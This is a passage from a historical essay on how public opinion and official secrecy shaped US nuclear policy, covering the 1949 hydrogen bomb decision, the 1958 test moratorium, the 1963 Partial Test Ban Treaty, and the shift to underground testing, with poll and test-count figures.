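Then in February 1946 the press reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic information in Canada and the United States. Public support for military control rose, and Truman backed away from full civilian control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the story may have come from Groves or from the FBI. If Groves was the source, an official used selected secrets to create public demand for more secrecy.

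The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed that August, gave the scientists their civilian agency, the AEC. But the same law automatically made secret any information about atomic weapons and the production of their materials, unless the AEC released it. Anyone who passed it on to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also cut Britain off from this information, and the following January Britain secretly decided to build its own bomb.

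The campaign also drew scientists' attention away from international control. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy into civilian control than into analysing the international plans.

Secrecy soon went far beyond what was needed to keep bomb designs from the Soviet Union. In January 1946 military planners wrote a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. Since even the president hadn't known, the voters who told pollsters that the country should keep making bombs had no idea how many it had.

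### The hydrogen bomb decision

Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949. Graham writes that officials expected the public to become hysterical, and that this was a major reason they enlarged the stockpile and went ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The claim appears in a footnote without supporting documents, and the Soviet test also gave officials military reasons. But they were wrong about the public, whose support for negotiating international control rose to over 60% after the announcement.

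The AEC turned for advice to its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer. The 1946 Act had created this nine-member body to advise on scientific and technical matters, as Buckley, Conant and colleagues (1952) explain in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*. The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) shows that the committee met on 29 and 30 October and consulted, among others, a senior State Department official, the AEC's intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Outside these circles, a few weapons scientists and the members of the congressional committee on atomic energy knew that there was a decision to make, but the public did not.

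All eight members who attended opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". In the same report they recommended producing more material for atomic bombs and developing smaller ones for the battlefield, so they were not against nuclear weapons in general. Their reasons for rejecting the Super went well beyond technical advice, and they split into two groups over those reasons.

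Six of the committee's members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb, and hoped that its restraint would set an example. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to tell the American public and the world that it was wrong to begin developing such a weapon, and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop one. Oppenheimer later played down the word "never". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that he said at his 1954 security hearing that the committee had told the AEC its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent".

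The committee also wanted the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy. Instead the public learned of the Super by accident, after Senator Edwin Johnson, arguing on television on 1 November for tighter secrecy, mentioned that American scientists were working on a bomb far more powerful than the ones dropped on Japan. *The Washington Post* reported the remark later that month. By then the scientists' movement was discussing atomic policy again, and the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) for 30 November printed a call from members at the Brookhaven laboratory for a less rigid American position on international control. But the committee's arguments remained secret, so people outside the government could not use them.

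Truman took advice from Acheson (now secretary of state), the defence secretary and a reluctant Lilienthal. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

### Would an open debate have changed the outcome?

In a Gallup poll just before the announcement, 49% said that the country should try again to agree with Russia on control of the atom bomb before trying to make a hydrogen bomb. In a second poll soon after the announcement, 69% said that the country should try again to agree with Russia on control of both bombs.

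People were answering different questions in January and February. In January they had to accept a possible delay to the hydrogen bomb in return for another attempt at talks. In February they could support both talks and the bomb, and a good part of the extra 20 points may be people who wanted both. Graham, however, treats the difference as a dramatic change of attitude, and points out that support rose even more among college graduates, from 50% to 79%.

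The first question better indicates what an open debate might have done. About half the public would have tried diplomacy first, even though the Soviet Union had just broken the American monopoly. That is more than most officials would have guessed, and Truman could have used it to justify a short delay. It isn't evidence that people would have given up the hydrogen bomb if the talks failed. In the surveys from October 1947 to October 1949, fewer than 15% thought international control had a good chance of success. By March 1950, only 25% wanted the government to do more to reach an agreement.

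Of the committee's proposals, Fermi and Rabi's would have had the better chance with voters. Most Americans disliked giving up weapons on their own, as the six-member majority proposed. Fermi and Rabi's pledge, which other countries also had to join, was much closer to what people told pollsters they wanted. If the committee had been able to argue in public, the most likely result would have been an American offer to Moscow, followed by a hydrogen bomb some months later if Stalin refused or seemed to be cheating. We can't know whether Stalin would have accepted, but his record on international control isn't encouraging.

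Officials did, to some extent, want to keep frightening facts from voters. A Joint Chiefs report from the late 1940s, which Zaidi and Dafoe quote, warned that impressing "the horrors of future wars of mass destruction" on democratic peoples while people in police states stayed ignorant could endanger security. But it is hard to see the secrecy of these years as a way around public opposition, because most Americans wanted to keep the secret of the bomb and, from 1946, to keep making bombs. The government hid the debate over the hydrogen bomb, but the public would probably have let it build the bomb anyway.

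## Why did the nuclear powers stop testing in the air?

The United States kept testing for four years after the Bravo test, then joined a temporary halt in the autumn of 1958 and stopped testing in the air permanently in 1963. Pressure from American voters doesn't explain the 1958 halt, because in April, a few months before it began, they opposed stopping American tests by about 60% to 28%.

In private, officials worried mostly about opinion abroad, which they feared could cost the United States its allies. This worry did not sway Eisenhower in March 1958, but it did a few weeks later, after the Soviet Union had announced a halt to its tests and government scientists had advised that the United States could accept one too. Many of the secret papers are now in the State Department's series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, so anyone can compare what officials said at the time with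 what they remembered afterwards.

### Early refusals

The first proposal for a halt came from inside the US government, before the Bravo test. On 5 February 1954 Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, asked Eisenhower to consider a moratorium on large tests, according to the *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), a list that officials drew up. Nehru made his public appeal on 2 April. Within days Dulles suggested that the government look into stopping hydrogen bomb tests. By late June he had recommended against it, and the National Security Council (NSC), the president's committee of senior foreign policy and defence officials, agreed.

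That October a British diplomat, speaking for the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, suggested that the West could propose a moratorium purely for propaganda, since there was no risk that Moscow would accept. Washington turned down even that. In November Dulles talked the French prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, out of calling at the United Nations for a halt to testing.

Murray proposed a halt again in 1955, and the government again studied the idea and rejected it. Eisenhower would accept a halt only as part of a wider disarmament agreement with safeguards. Murray did not oppose nuclear weapons themselves. In a later letter to Eisenhower, *Letter From the Commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission (Murray)*, he asked the president to stop multi-megaton tests while "greatly accelerating tests of very small weapons".

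In a memo of June 1955, Dulles warned that the United States could not resist popular demands for arms limits without "forfeiting the good will of our allies" and losing the support of many Americans (Wittner 2008, *Why Today's Peace Activists Should Not Be Discouraged*). He concluded that Washington had to support some plan for limiting arms. But that same month, Eisenhower approved the advice against a test moratorium. For the time being, the government responded to the pressure by talking about disarmament in general, which did not require it to cancel any tests.

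### Stevenson's proposal and the plan Eisenhower dropped

Stevenson first suggested a test moratorium in April 1956, returned to it on 5 September, and made it a main theme of his presidential campaign in October. Afterwards, leading Democrats claimed that Eisenhower had been ready to do much the same but dropped the idea because Stevenson had taken it up. The political scientist Barry Steiner, in *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election*, checked the claim against declassified papers and found it largely true.

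On 31 August, five days before Stevenson's September speech, Robert Murphy, a senior State Department official, sent a plan to Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament. It called for the United States to announce unilaterally that it was stopping hydrogen bomb tests and other large tests for one year. Dulles had approved a draft announcement. Even Strauss had conceded in July that "overriding political considerations" might justify a limit on testing. Murphy argued that the United States was isolated because both the Soviet Union and Britain wanted to deal with tests separately from general disarmament.

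The plan also would not have required the United States to cancel any Pacific tests. It had none scheduled for "well over a year" and could use the pause to prepare the next series. The Soviet Union had just resumed testing, so the announcement would have embarrassed it.

Eisenhower never acted on the plan. Steiner thinks he had probably rejected it by 11 September, because officials who knew about it discussed testing at the White House that day without mentioning it. In October Eisenhower told voters that it would be "foolish" to announce a unilateral halt, although his own advisers had recommended one. Steiner notes that Stevenson seems to have had a joint halt in mind. Casting Stevenson's proposal as unilateral was a clever attack, given what most Americans thought about unilateral and joint halts.

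Steiner believes Eisenhower would probably have announced the pause if Stevenson had not publicly called for a halt. The dates fit, but Steiner cites no document in which Eisenhower gives his reasons, and part of the case rests on what people did not say at a meeting. If he is right, the most prominent public call for a halt in those years delayed the first American one. The delay made little difference, because the pause would have stopped no planned tests and so would not have slowed any weapon.

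Steiner also argues that American security interests did not change between 1956 and 1958, so they cannot explain why Eisenhower later agreed to stop testing. This argument is less convincing, since the government's scientists had by then revised their judgement of what the United States would lose by stopping.

### The appeals of 1957

In April 1957 Oslo radio broadcast an appeal by Albert Schweitzer, the missionary doctor and Nobel peace laureate, against nuclear testing. In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, in 1957, and the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament followed a few months later. Pacifists sailed boats towards the Pacific test zones.

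Polls abroad were bad for Washington. In surveys from 1957 and 1958 that Wittner collects, 76% of people in Britain backed an agreement to end tests, and 89% in Japan supported a worldwide ban on testing and making nuclear weapons. In late 1957, majorities in eight countries, from 55% in Brazil to 76% in Norway, thought that hydrogen bomb tests would harm future generations. Most of these people, like most Americans, wanted an agreement that bound everybody. In New Delhi, however, 90% thought that the United States should stop testing unilaterally.

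According to Wittner, Eisenhower told Edward Teller, a leading hydrogen bomb designer, and other weapons scientists in June 1957 that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". He mentioned both divided opinion at home and hostile opinion abroad.

Eisenhower's public offer in the summer of 1957 was still cautious. On 21 August he said that the United States would suspend tests for up to two years if the Soviet Union agreed that, within that time, all sides would permanently stop producing nuclear material for weapons and let inspectors check (Eisenhower 1957, *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension*). The Soviet Union, which had less of that material, was not interested. Twelve days before making the offer, Eisenhower had approved Hardtack, a large series of tests for 1958 (Strauss 1957, *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L.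 Strauss*).

In October 1957, a year before the halt, Eisenhower gave public opinion as a reason to keep testing. Rabi, the physicist who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, told him on 29 October that it was a tragedy that the United States had not stopped testing before the Soviet Union's latest series. Eisenhower replied that he had often said the side in the lead should stop and freeze its advantage. But according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), he could not see how to explain such a reversal "in terms of our public opinion, and the opinion of our allies".

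### What changed between March and May 1958?

By early 1958 some officials thought they had already lost the argument abroad. An unsigned *Memorandum to the President* (1958), dated 14 February, complained that people expected a halt "forced from a reluctant United States by the pressure of righteous world opinion". It called for a campaign to explain the benefits of testing.

Dulles preferred to concede a halt to testing before Moscow could take the credit for one. Intelligence agencies expected the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to announce a halt within days. On 24 March Dulles proposed that Eisenhower declare a two-year halt to American tests, starting after Hardtack. According to his own *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, Dulles argued that "good world opinion was vital to our cause in the long run". Strauss strongly opposed the idea, as did Donald Quarles, the deputy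 secretary of defence, and General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The proposal was dropped at the meeting.

In Wittner's version, Dulles pressed for a halt, the hawks "fought back ferociously" and Eisenhower could not make up his mind. That leaves out Dulles's own doubts. Concern for opinion abroad gave him a reason to stop testing, but it later made him hesitate too. He wrote that he was particularly impressed by Twining's suggestion that allies might think the Americans had become frightened, and he worried that an announcement without warning would embarrass the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer. The next day, according to *Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster*, Strauss told the White House that Dulles had come round to Strauss's view. Strauss was not a neutral witness, but his claim fits what Dulles had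 written.

On 31 March the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, and Khrushchev called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The Soviet Union gave up little by stopping, since it had just finished a series of tests that Eisenhower described as "of unprecedented intensity". According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, Eisenhower answered on 8 April by offering technical talks on how to police a halt.

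The scientific advice changed in the same weeks. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had been studying whether anyone could monitor a test ban and what each side would lose by it. Its members included weapons designers, military officers and intelligence officials, and it reported on 27 March, according to the notes on sources in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. That was three days after Dulles let his proposal drop. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, then took the question to the President's Science Advisory Committee. It concluded that an inspected halt to testing after Hardtack would be in America's military interest, because the United States would then be ahead in warheads.

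Dulles raised a halt to testing again on 26 April, at a meeting with four outside advisers on disarmament, according to the record enclosed in *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958). He told them that without some step towards arms control the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years. He asked whether they wanted better weapons "at the cost of moral isolation of the United States". Strauss called testing a false issue, since in his view the danger came from nuclear war. He also doubted that a halt would win much goodwill, and pointed out that the popularity of Eisenhower's earlier "Atoms for Peace" proposal had soon faded.

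The advisers supported a halt partly because of foreign opinion. Two of them, Robert Lovett and John McCloy, also hoped an early announcement would weaken demands for a summit with Khrushchev, which they thought would go badly for the West in central Europe.

On 30 April Dulles wrote to Eisenhower that the "slight military gains" from more tests seemed smaller than the political losses. In the same letter, which is in the State Department papers, he admitted that his summary perhaps made the discussion sound more definite than it was. Wittner reports that Eisenhower telephoned the next morning to agree.

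The five weeks between the refusal and the agreement are the closest this history comes to an experiment, because foreign publics disliked the tests about as much on 24 March as on 1 May while other things changed. The Soviet Union stopped testing, which made continued American testing look much worse, and Killian's committee weakened the military case against stopping. Protest abroad still mattered a good deal, because Khrushchev's announcement would have put little pressure on Washington if people in Tokyo and London had not cared about the tests.

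### The weapons scientists' alternative

Eisenhower had agreed to the halt in principle, but Britain would not give up testing unless it could obtain American test results, which the 1946 Atomic Energy Act had cut off. Congress amended the law, effective 2 July, and Dulles reported in August that Britain was now willing to go along. Securing the halt therefore involved sharing American weapons knowledge with another country.

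Eisenhower also expected the halt to come soon, so he wanted the weapons builders to hurry. On 10 July, he was inclined to tell the AEC to add to Hardtack any further tests it really needed, according to Dulles's assistant Joseph Greene (1958) in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*.

In Geneva, meanwhile, scientists from East and West were working out how to detect secret tests. American weapons scientists saw that this could lead to a complete test ban. On 30 July, Teller, who now directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, and the AEC commissioner Willard Libby proposed two alternatives in a message that the State Department (1958) has since published. The two powers could each limit their fallout to a fixed amount a year, or they could ban fallout beyond their test sites and let everyone test underground. Otherwise, Teller and Libby warned,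 "we may be forced by public opinion" to stop testing completely.

They thought that people objected to fallout and would stop objecting if it were removed. The State Department did not think this would be enough, and Christian Herter enclosed its reasons in *Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter to the President’s Special Assistant*. The department expected the plan to look like a retreat, because the West had been talking about a suspension. It expected Moscow to refuse the plan and keep exploiting the issue, while escaping the inspections it had partly accepted in Geneva. It also thought the plan would neither stop more countries from developing bombs nor preserve the American lead.

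In early August, Dulles told defence officials that he would have liked to keep testing and had at first favoured the plan, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. But he said that if the United States continued, Japan could not support it, and neither would the governments "likely to come into power" in Britain and Germany. He considered the danger of being "isolated, encircled and strangled" greater than that of a massive atomic attack, as long as the United States could still retaliate.

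Dulles was thinking about elections in allied countries, where British and German protesters might help elect governments that would remove American bases. He was guessing, and he may have been exaggerating to win an argument. The Conservatives won the next election in Britain, and Adenauer's party won the next one in West Germany. But Dulles was speaking in private to men who wanted more tests, and he evidently thought this was his best argument.

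Quarles gave way for a different reason. He called the AEC's plan rational but thought that by going to Geneva the United States had already committed itself to stop testing if both sides could agree on inspection.

Wittner writes that on 12 August Eisenhower told Teller and others that the new hydrogen weapons were not "as powerful as is world opinion today" in pushing the United States towards certain policies. On 22 August Eisenhower announced that American tests would stop from 31 October while the powers negotiated a treaty. Dulles (1958) had asked for simple wording the day before, in *Telegram Secto 13 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*, because he hoped the statement would add to America's "prestige and influence in world opinion". A week after the announcement, Eisenhower approved another round of explosions in Nevada before the deadline. McCone (1958), who had just succeeded Strauss,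 had requested them in *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (McCone)*.

### Why the moratorium ended

Test-ban negotiations between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing that autumn while the other two finished their own series, fired its last shots before the pause in early November. None of the three tested again for almost three years. Each government kept extending its own promise not to test, without a treaty or inspectors.

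The talks ran into trouble over small underground explosions. The experts had discussed a network of 170 stations that would detect most explosions down to 5 kilotons, and a larger one of 650 that would go down to 1 kiloton. When they designed these networks, there had been only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1958) records that Teller told Strauss in December that the American delegation had misjudged how easy such tests were to detect. Teller wanted to keep testing, but the results of that autumn's Nevada explosions supported his claim.

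Seismic stations could detect an underground explosion but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders regarded foreign inspectors as spies, as Stalin had in 1946, and wanted as few visits as possible.

In April 1959, Eisenhower proposed starting with a ban on atmospheric tests alone, but Khrushchev refused. In August 1960, McCone complained that the British wanted to ban all tests, while the Americans wanted to ban only those they could police. Eisenhower told him that he had seen nothing to support that claim, according to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*.

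The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961. Khrushchev blamed tension over Berlin and the tests France had carried out since 1960. The leaders of the non-aligned countries were opening a conference in Belgrade that same day, which suggests he was not very worried about world opinion. Andrei Sakharov, the leading Soviet hydrogen bomb designer, had objected that summer, and Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians. The head of the CIA, Allen Dulles, had predicted roughly this outcome in August 1958, when he said that Moscow would not cheat on a ban if it was likely to be caught, but might find an excuse to denounce it.

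Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later but took much longer to decide on tests in the air. At an NSC meeting on 2 November, he did not want to leave the impression that the meeting had decided to resume them, according to the State Department's *Notes on National Security Council Meeting*. Wittner quotes minutes from that month in which Kennedy doubted that the country could ever test in Nevada again "for domestic political reasons". This is an unusual case of a president privately worrying about voters at home. The worry did not constrain him for long, though. The United States set off four small explosions at or near the surface in Nevada the following July.

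His officials tried to change opinion abroad as well as respond to it. In 1961 the broadcaster Edward Murrow, in *Memorandum From the Director of the U.S. Information Agency (Murrow)*, proposed a worldwide campaign to blame Moscow for the lack of a treaty. As part of this, the CIA would secretly start a petition by local groups abroad. When American tests in the Pacific began in April 1962, people demonstrated at the embassy in Tokyo, but Battle, in *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27*, found the Japanese reaction fairly restrained and thought that Washington's preparations had helped. The Soviet tests must have helped more, because it was hard to blame the United States alone for preventing a halt to testing when the Soviet Union had just broken one.

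### The 1963 treaty

In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties in Geneva. One banned all tests and required inspections, while the other banned all but underground tests and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both.

Two months later the Cuban missile crisis brought the two powers close to war. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he could accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Americans had been asking for many more and came down only to seven. Khrushchev believed that American contacts had told him three would be enough, and felt cheated. Kennedy asked Cousins, the co-chair of SANE, to try to ease the dispute when he met Khrushchev privately in the spring. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. On 2 July Khrushchev said that he would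 accept a ban that left out underground tests. Because they no longer had to agree on inspections, the negotiators finished in ten days.

The treaty bans all nuclear explosions except underground ones, and allows those only if no radioactive debris leaves the tester's territory. It doesn't limit the number or size of the weapons a country can make. It has no expiry date, but a country can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Any country may join, but France and China refused. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September.

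### Who or what deserves the credit?

Wittner credits the protest movement. He compares leaving it out of a history of nuclear restraint to leaving the civil rights movement out of a history of civil rights laws. Graham thinks that broad public support for a mutual ban mattered more than the fear of fallout that drove the protesters. The historian Benjamin Greene stresses scientific advice. He argues that Eisenhower had long been interested in a ban but heard mainly from its opponents until Killian and his committee arrived at the end of 1957. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista focuses on scientists from both sides of the Cold War who met one another and lobbied their own governments, including the Soviet one. Other writers emphasise the shock of the missile crisis, or the wish of both powers to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

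| Explanation | Dates that fit | Dates that do not |
|---|---|---|
| The protest movement (Wittner) | Dulles and Eisenhower cite hostile opinion abroad throughout 1957 and 1958 | Protest failed to stop tests from 1954 to 1957, or to prevent their return in 1961 and 1962 |
| American support for a mutual ban (Graham) | The 1963 treaty bound both sides, as most Americans wanted | Americans had wanted this since at least 1955 |
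| Scientific advice (Benjamin Greene) | New advice arrived between the refusal of March 1958 and the decision of May | Scientists could not settle the inspection dispute from 1959 to 1963 |
| Scientists across borders (Evangelista) | Sakharov and a colleague suggested a partial ban to Soviet officials in 1962 | Khrushchev overruled Sakharov in 1961 |
| The Cuban missile crisis | Khrushchev refused a partial ban before it and accepted one after it | The 1958 halt and the West's offer of a partial ban both came first |
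| Stopping the spread of the bomb | Officials named it as a reason for a halt in 1958, and China was close to a bomb by 1963 | The treaty did not stop France or China |

No single row in the table explains both the 1958 moratorium and the 1963 treaty. For 1958, the best explanation combines foreign protest, the Soviet halt and Killian's advice. For 1963, the main puzzle is why Khrushchev accepted a partial ban after refusing Washington's offers of one in 1959 and 1962. The missile crisis is probably part of the answer, as is his quarrel with China, which was becoming public that July and left him with less reason to protect Beijing's plans for a bomb.

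Two well-placed members of the Kennedy administration support Wittner's view. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave the main credit for the treaty to the American protest groups SANE and Women Strike for Peace. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that it "was achieved primarily by world opinion". Wiesner supported a ban and may have been generous to his allies, but Bundy had no obvious reason to flatter protesters. However, Moscow changed its position in 1963, and their testimony is weaker evidence about Moscow than about Washington.

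Wittner's description of the 1961 and 1962 tests as the "last gasps of the nuclear hawks" is hard to accept. The two powers set off more nuclear explosions in 1962 than the whole world has in any other year, and most Americans approved of the decision to resume testing.

Graham argues that public opinion affects policy when leaders find out what ordinary people think and talk to them in terms they already accept. This explains the final stage better than the earlier ones. In 1963 Kennedy had polls that showed strong support for a mutual ban, and he presented the treaty as one. This probably helped him in the Senate, but it cannot have done much to bring about the talks in Moscow.

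Concern about the spread of the bomb seems to have been more of a supporting reason. In April 1957 Dulles told a Japanese visitor that the United States worried more about the spread of atomic weapons than about tests, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1957). He still opposed a separate halt to testing, so the concern alone was not enough.

### Why did underground tests stay legal?

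The simplest reason is that a ban on tests in the air needed no on-site inspections, because an explosion in the air releases debris that other countries can collect outside the tester's borders. The Americans thought a ban on underground tests would need inspections, and they and the Soviets never agreed on how many.

The American military and the weapons laboratories did not want a complete ban. During the August 1958 discussion, Quarles insisted that the United States should keep the right to conduct tests too small for the monitoring system to detect reliably. Wiesner asked whether he would still want tests as small as 50 tons if the system could detect 1 kiloton, and Quarles said yes. He argued that the Soviet Union would secretly do anything that others could not detect. McCone feared that a long halt would break up the laboratories' teams. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty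 only on conditions that included a vigorous programme of underground tests.

The people who wanted to stop testing in the air also accepted underground testing early on. Dulles's draft announcement of March 1958 said that much of any future American testing could take place underground, "so that no radiation would enter the atmosphere". According to Dulles's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Dulles and the Chairman*, Strauss told him later that spring that Washington could promise to hold only tests without fallout. That August, the State Department rejected Teller and Libby's proposal as too weak, but under its own plan, too, any tests after the suspension would be underground.

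In August 1958, Killian wrote to Herter that the United States should follow the State Department and suspend all tests if it wanted to ease tension or freeze Soviet weapons development. It could take the AEC's approach, he wrote, if it wanted to keep developing weapons while partly meeting public concern about fallout. The 1963 treaty was very close to the AEC's approach. Teller had helped propose that approach, but by 1963 he wanted tests in the air as well, and he urged the Senate to vote against the treaty.

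## Did the test ban slow weapons development, or only move the tests below ground?

After the 1963 treaty, the American weapons laboratories tested only underground, and they tested more often than before the moratorium, averaging about 39 tests a year over the next ten years, up from about 24 a year between 1951 and 1958. The treaty did end the largest explosions and some experiments that were impossible underground, and it seems to have slowed Soviet testing for a few years. It also greatly reduced fallout.

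### Clean bombs and buried bombs

The laboratories began looking for ways to reduce fallout well before the treaty. As the public grew more sensitive to fallout, the rules for testing in Nevada became stricter. By 1956 designers were trying smaller explosions, bombs that relied less on fission, and underground tests, according to *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of a study for the US Congress.

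Officials called a hydrogen bomb with little fission a "clean bomb". Much of the fission in an ordinary hydrogen bomb takes place in a layer of uranium-238 around the fusion fuel. If designers replace that uranium with a metal such as lead, the bomb leaves far less radioactive residue. The United States tested such a device, Navajo, in the Pacific in July 1956. It yielded about 4.5 megatons, only about 5% of it from fission.

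Public opinion clearly affected what designers worked on in this case, but it also gave them a new argument for testing. In June 1957 Strauss, Teller and other scientists told Eisenhower that they needed more tests to develop bombs without fallout, an argument that also appealed to about half the public. The armed forces had less reason to want these clean bombs, since removing the uranium cut the yield roughly in half.

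Soviet designers used the same method in the largest nuclear explosion in history, on 30 October 1961. They replaced uranium with lead, which kept the fallout fairly low for a bomb of that size. The test still released about 50 megatons, and NRDC's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* puts the design's full yield at 100 or 150 megatons.

Even a clean bomb needed a fission explosion to set it off, so only burying the test could get rid of fallout altogether. Teller and the geophysicist Dave Griggs proposed an underground test early in 1956. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Rainier event* mentions growing concern about tests in the air, but also notes that crews would no longer have to wait for the right weather. Another account from the laboratory describes Teller and Griggs as interested mainly in how the energy would pass into the rock and what seismic waves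 it would produce. The laboratories might therefore have tried underground testing even if nobody had protested, though probably not on the same scale.

In July 1957, American weapons scientists set off a device called Pascal-A at the bottom of an open hole 499 feet deep, and it shot radioactive material out of the top. On 19 September they fired Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, in a tunnel about 900 feet beneath a Nevada mesa. The end of the tunnel curved like a hook so that the blast would crush the passage shut before radioactive gas could escape, and the radioactivity stayed underground.

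### How the rock holds the explosion in

*Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* describes how the gas from an explosion is trapped below ground. Within tens of milliseconds, the heat vaporises the nearby rock and creates a bubble of very hot gas, mostly steam. The bubble expands for a few tenths of a second, until its pressure has dropped to roughly the weight of the rock above. The surrounding rock then springs back and locks together around the cavity like the stones of an arch. It now presses inwards harder than the gas pushes outwards, which closes cracks and stops new ones from forming. Crews also plug the hole they used to lower the device. The roof of the cavity often falls in within hours or days, and sometimes the collapse reaches the surface and leaves a crater.

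Molten rock collects at the bottom of the cavity and traps most of the radioactive products. Scientists drill down to take samples and use the mix of products to determine how well the device worked. They announced the Rainier test beforehand so that seismic stations in the United States and Canada could try to record it. After the test they drilled a series of holes from the mesa above, and about 15 months later they dug a tunnel into the cavity.

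A larger explosion needs a deeper hole, but the depth grows only with the cube root of the yield. The rule that American testers eventually used was:

Depth in feet = 400 × ∛(yield in kilotons), with a minimum of 600 feet

An explosion eight times as powerful therefore needs to be only twice as deep, and 150 kilotons needs about 2,100 feet. An earlier version of the rule used 300 instead of 400. Testers fired a shot called Blanca at the depth given by that earlier version on 30 October 1958, the day before the moratorium, and radioactive material broke through to the surface.

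For years, burying tests did not reliably contain the radioactivity. Many of the American underground tests from 1961 to 1963 leaked, though they released much less than tests in the air. In 1970 an underground test called Baneberry released a large radioactive cloud, which monitors tracked as far as the Canadian border. The AEC then stopped testing for seven months while it reviewed its methods.

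### Counting the tests

The American figures below come from *United States Nuclear Tests*, the Department of Energy's list, and include joint tests with Britain. The Soviet figures come from Russia's official 1996 list, which Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces, and the yields come from NRDC. Both countries' totals include some explosions for civil purposes, such as digging reservoirs.

| Period | American tests per year | Soviet tests per year | Soviet yield per year |
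|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–58, before the moratorium | 23.5 | 10.3 | 3.4 megatons |
| 1959–60, moratorium | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–62, testing resumes | 54.0 | 69.0 | 110.1 megatons |
| 1964–73, after the treaty | 39.2 | 17.4 | 1.9 megatons |

The United States and the Soviet Union tested about 70% more often in the decade after the 1963 treaty than in the 1950s. In 1963 itself, the United States carried out 47 tests, four of them with Britain, and the Soviet Union carried out none.

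The choice of starting point matters, however. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, many of them rushed to finish before the moratorium, and it never tested that often after the treaty. The average for 1957 to 1962 may be a fairer baseline, since it includes the rush before the moratorium, the years without tests and the rush afterward. Over those six years the United States averaged 36 tests a year and the Soviet Union 31. By that measure, the treaty made almost no difference to how often the United States tested, while Soviet testing fell by more than 40%.

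The six-year averages also suggest that the moratorium by itself didn't prevent many tests. The two governments seem to have moved many of them to the years before and after it.

The Soviet Union probably slowed down because it had more to learn about underground testing than the United States, which had done almost all its Nevada tests underground since September 1961. The Soviet Union stopped testing between December 1962 and March 1964, partly to prepare for large-scale underground testing, and then carried out only 9 tests in 1964 and 14 in 1965. The treaty seems to have caused a real delay, although Soviet testing would probably have slowed somewhat anyway after the huge series of 1961 and 1962.

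After the treaty, the size of the explosions changed far more than their number. The average Soviet test yielded about 1.6 megatons in 1961 and 1962, and about 0.11 megatons in the decade after the treaty. All Soviet tests from the treaty until 1990 released a total of 38 megatons, less than the one test of 30 October 1961. NRDC also gives a total of 38 megatons for US tests over the same period.

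Smaller explosions could still be very useful to designers. They can test a hydrogen bomb's fission trigger by itself, at a small yield. NRDC found that 453 of the 715 Soviet tests were below 20 kilotons and suggests that many of these were trigger tests.

### Building bombs without testing them

American weapons production sped up during the moratorium. The stockpile grew from 299 warheads in 1950 to 2,422 in 1955 and 18,638 in 1960, according to figures that the U.S. Department of Energy (1993) declassified. It tripled between 1958 and 1961. The government built 2,619 warheads in 1958, then 7,088 in 1959 and 7,178 in 1960, the two full years in which it held no tests.

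The factories were copying designs that already worked, so a halt to testing could not limit the number of weapons for at least several years, and perhaps not at all.

The U.S. stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads at the end of the 1967 fiscal year, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2024). It had grown by about 5,000 warheads a year between 1958 and 1961, then by only about 1,500 a year until the peak. The test ban treaty is a poor explanation for the slowdown, because production was already falling in 1961 and the treaty did not limit it.

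The stockpile's total explosive power fell from about 20,500 megatons in 1960 to about 10,900 in 1961, even though the number of warheads rose. The government retired 1,571 warheads that year. If those retirements explain the fall, the retired warheads must have averaged at least 6 megatons each. The United States was therefore already moving away from very large bombs two years before it agreed to stop testing them in the air.

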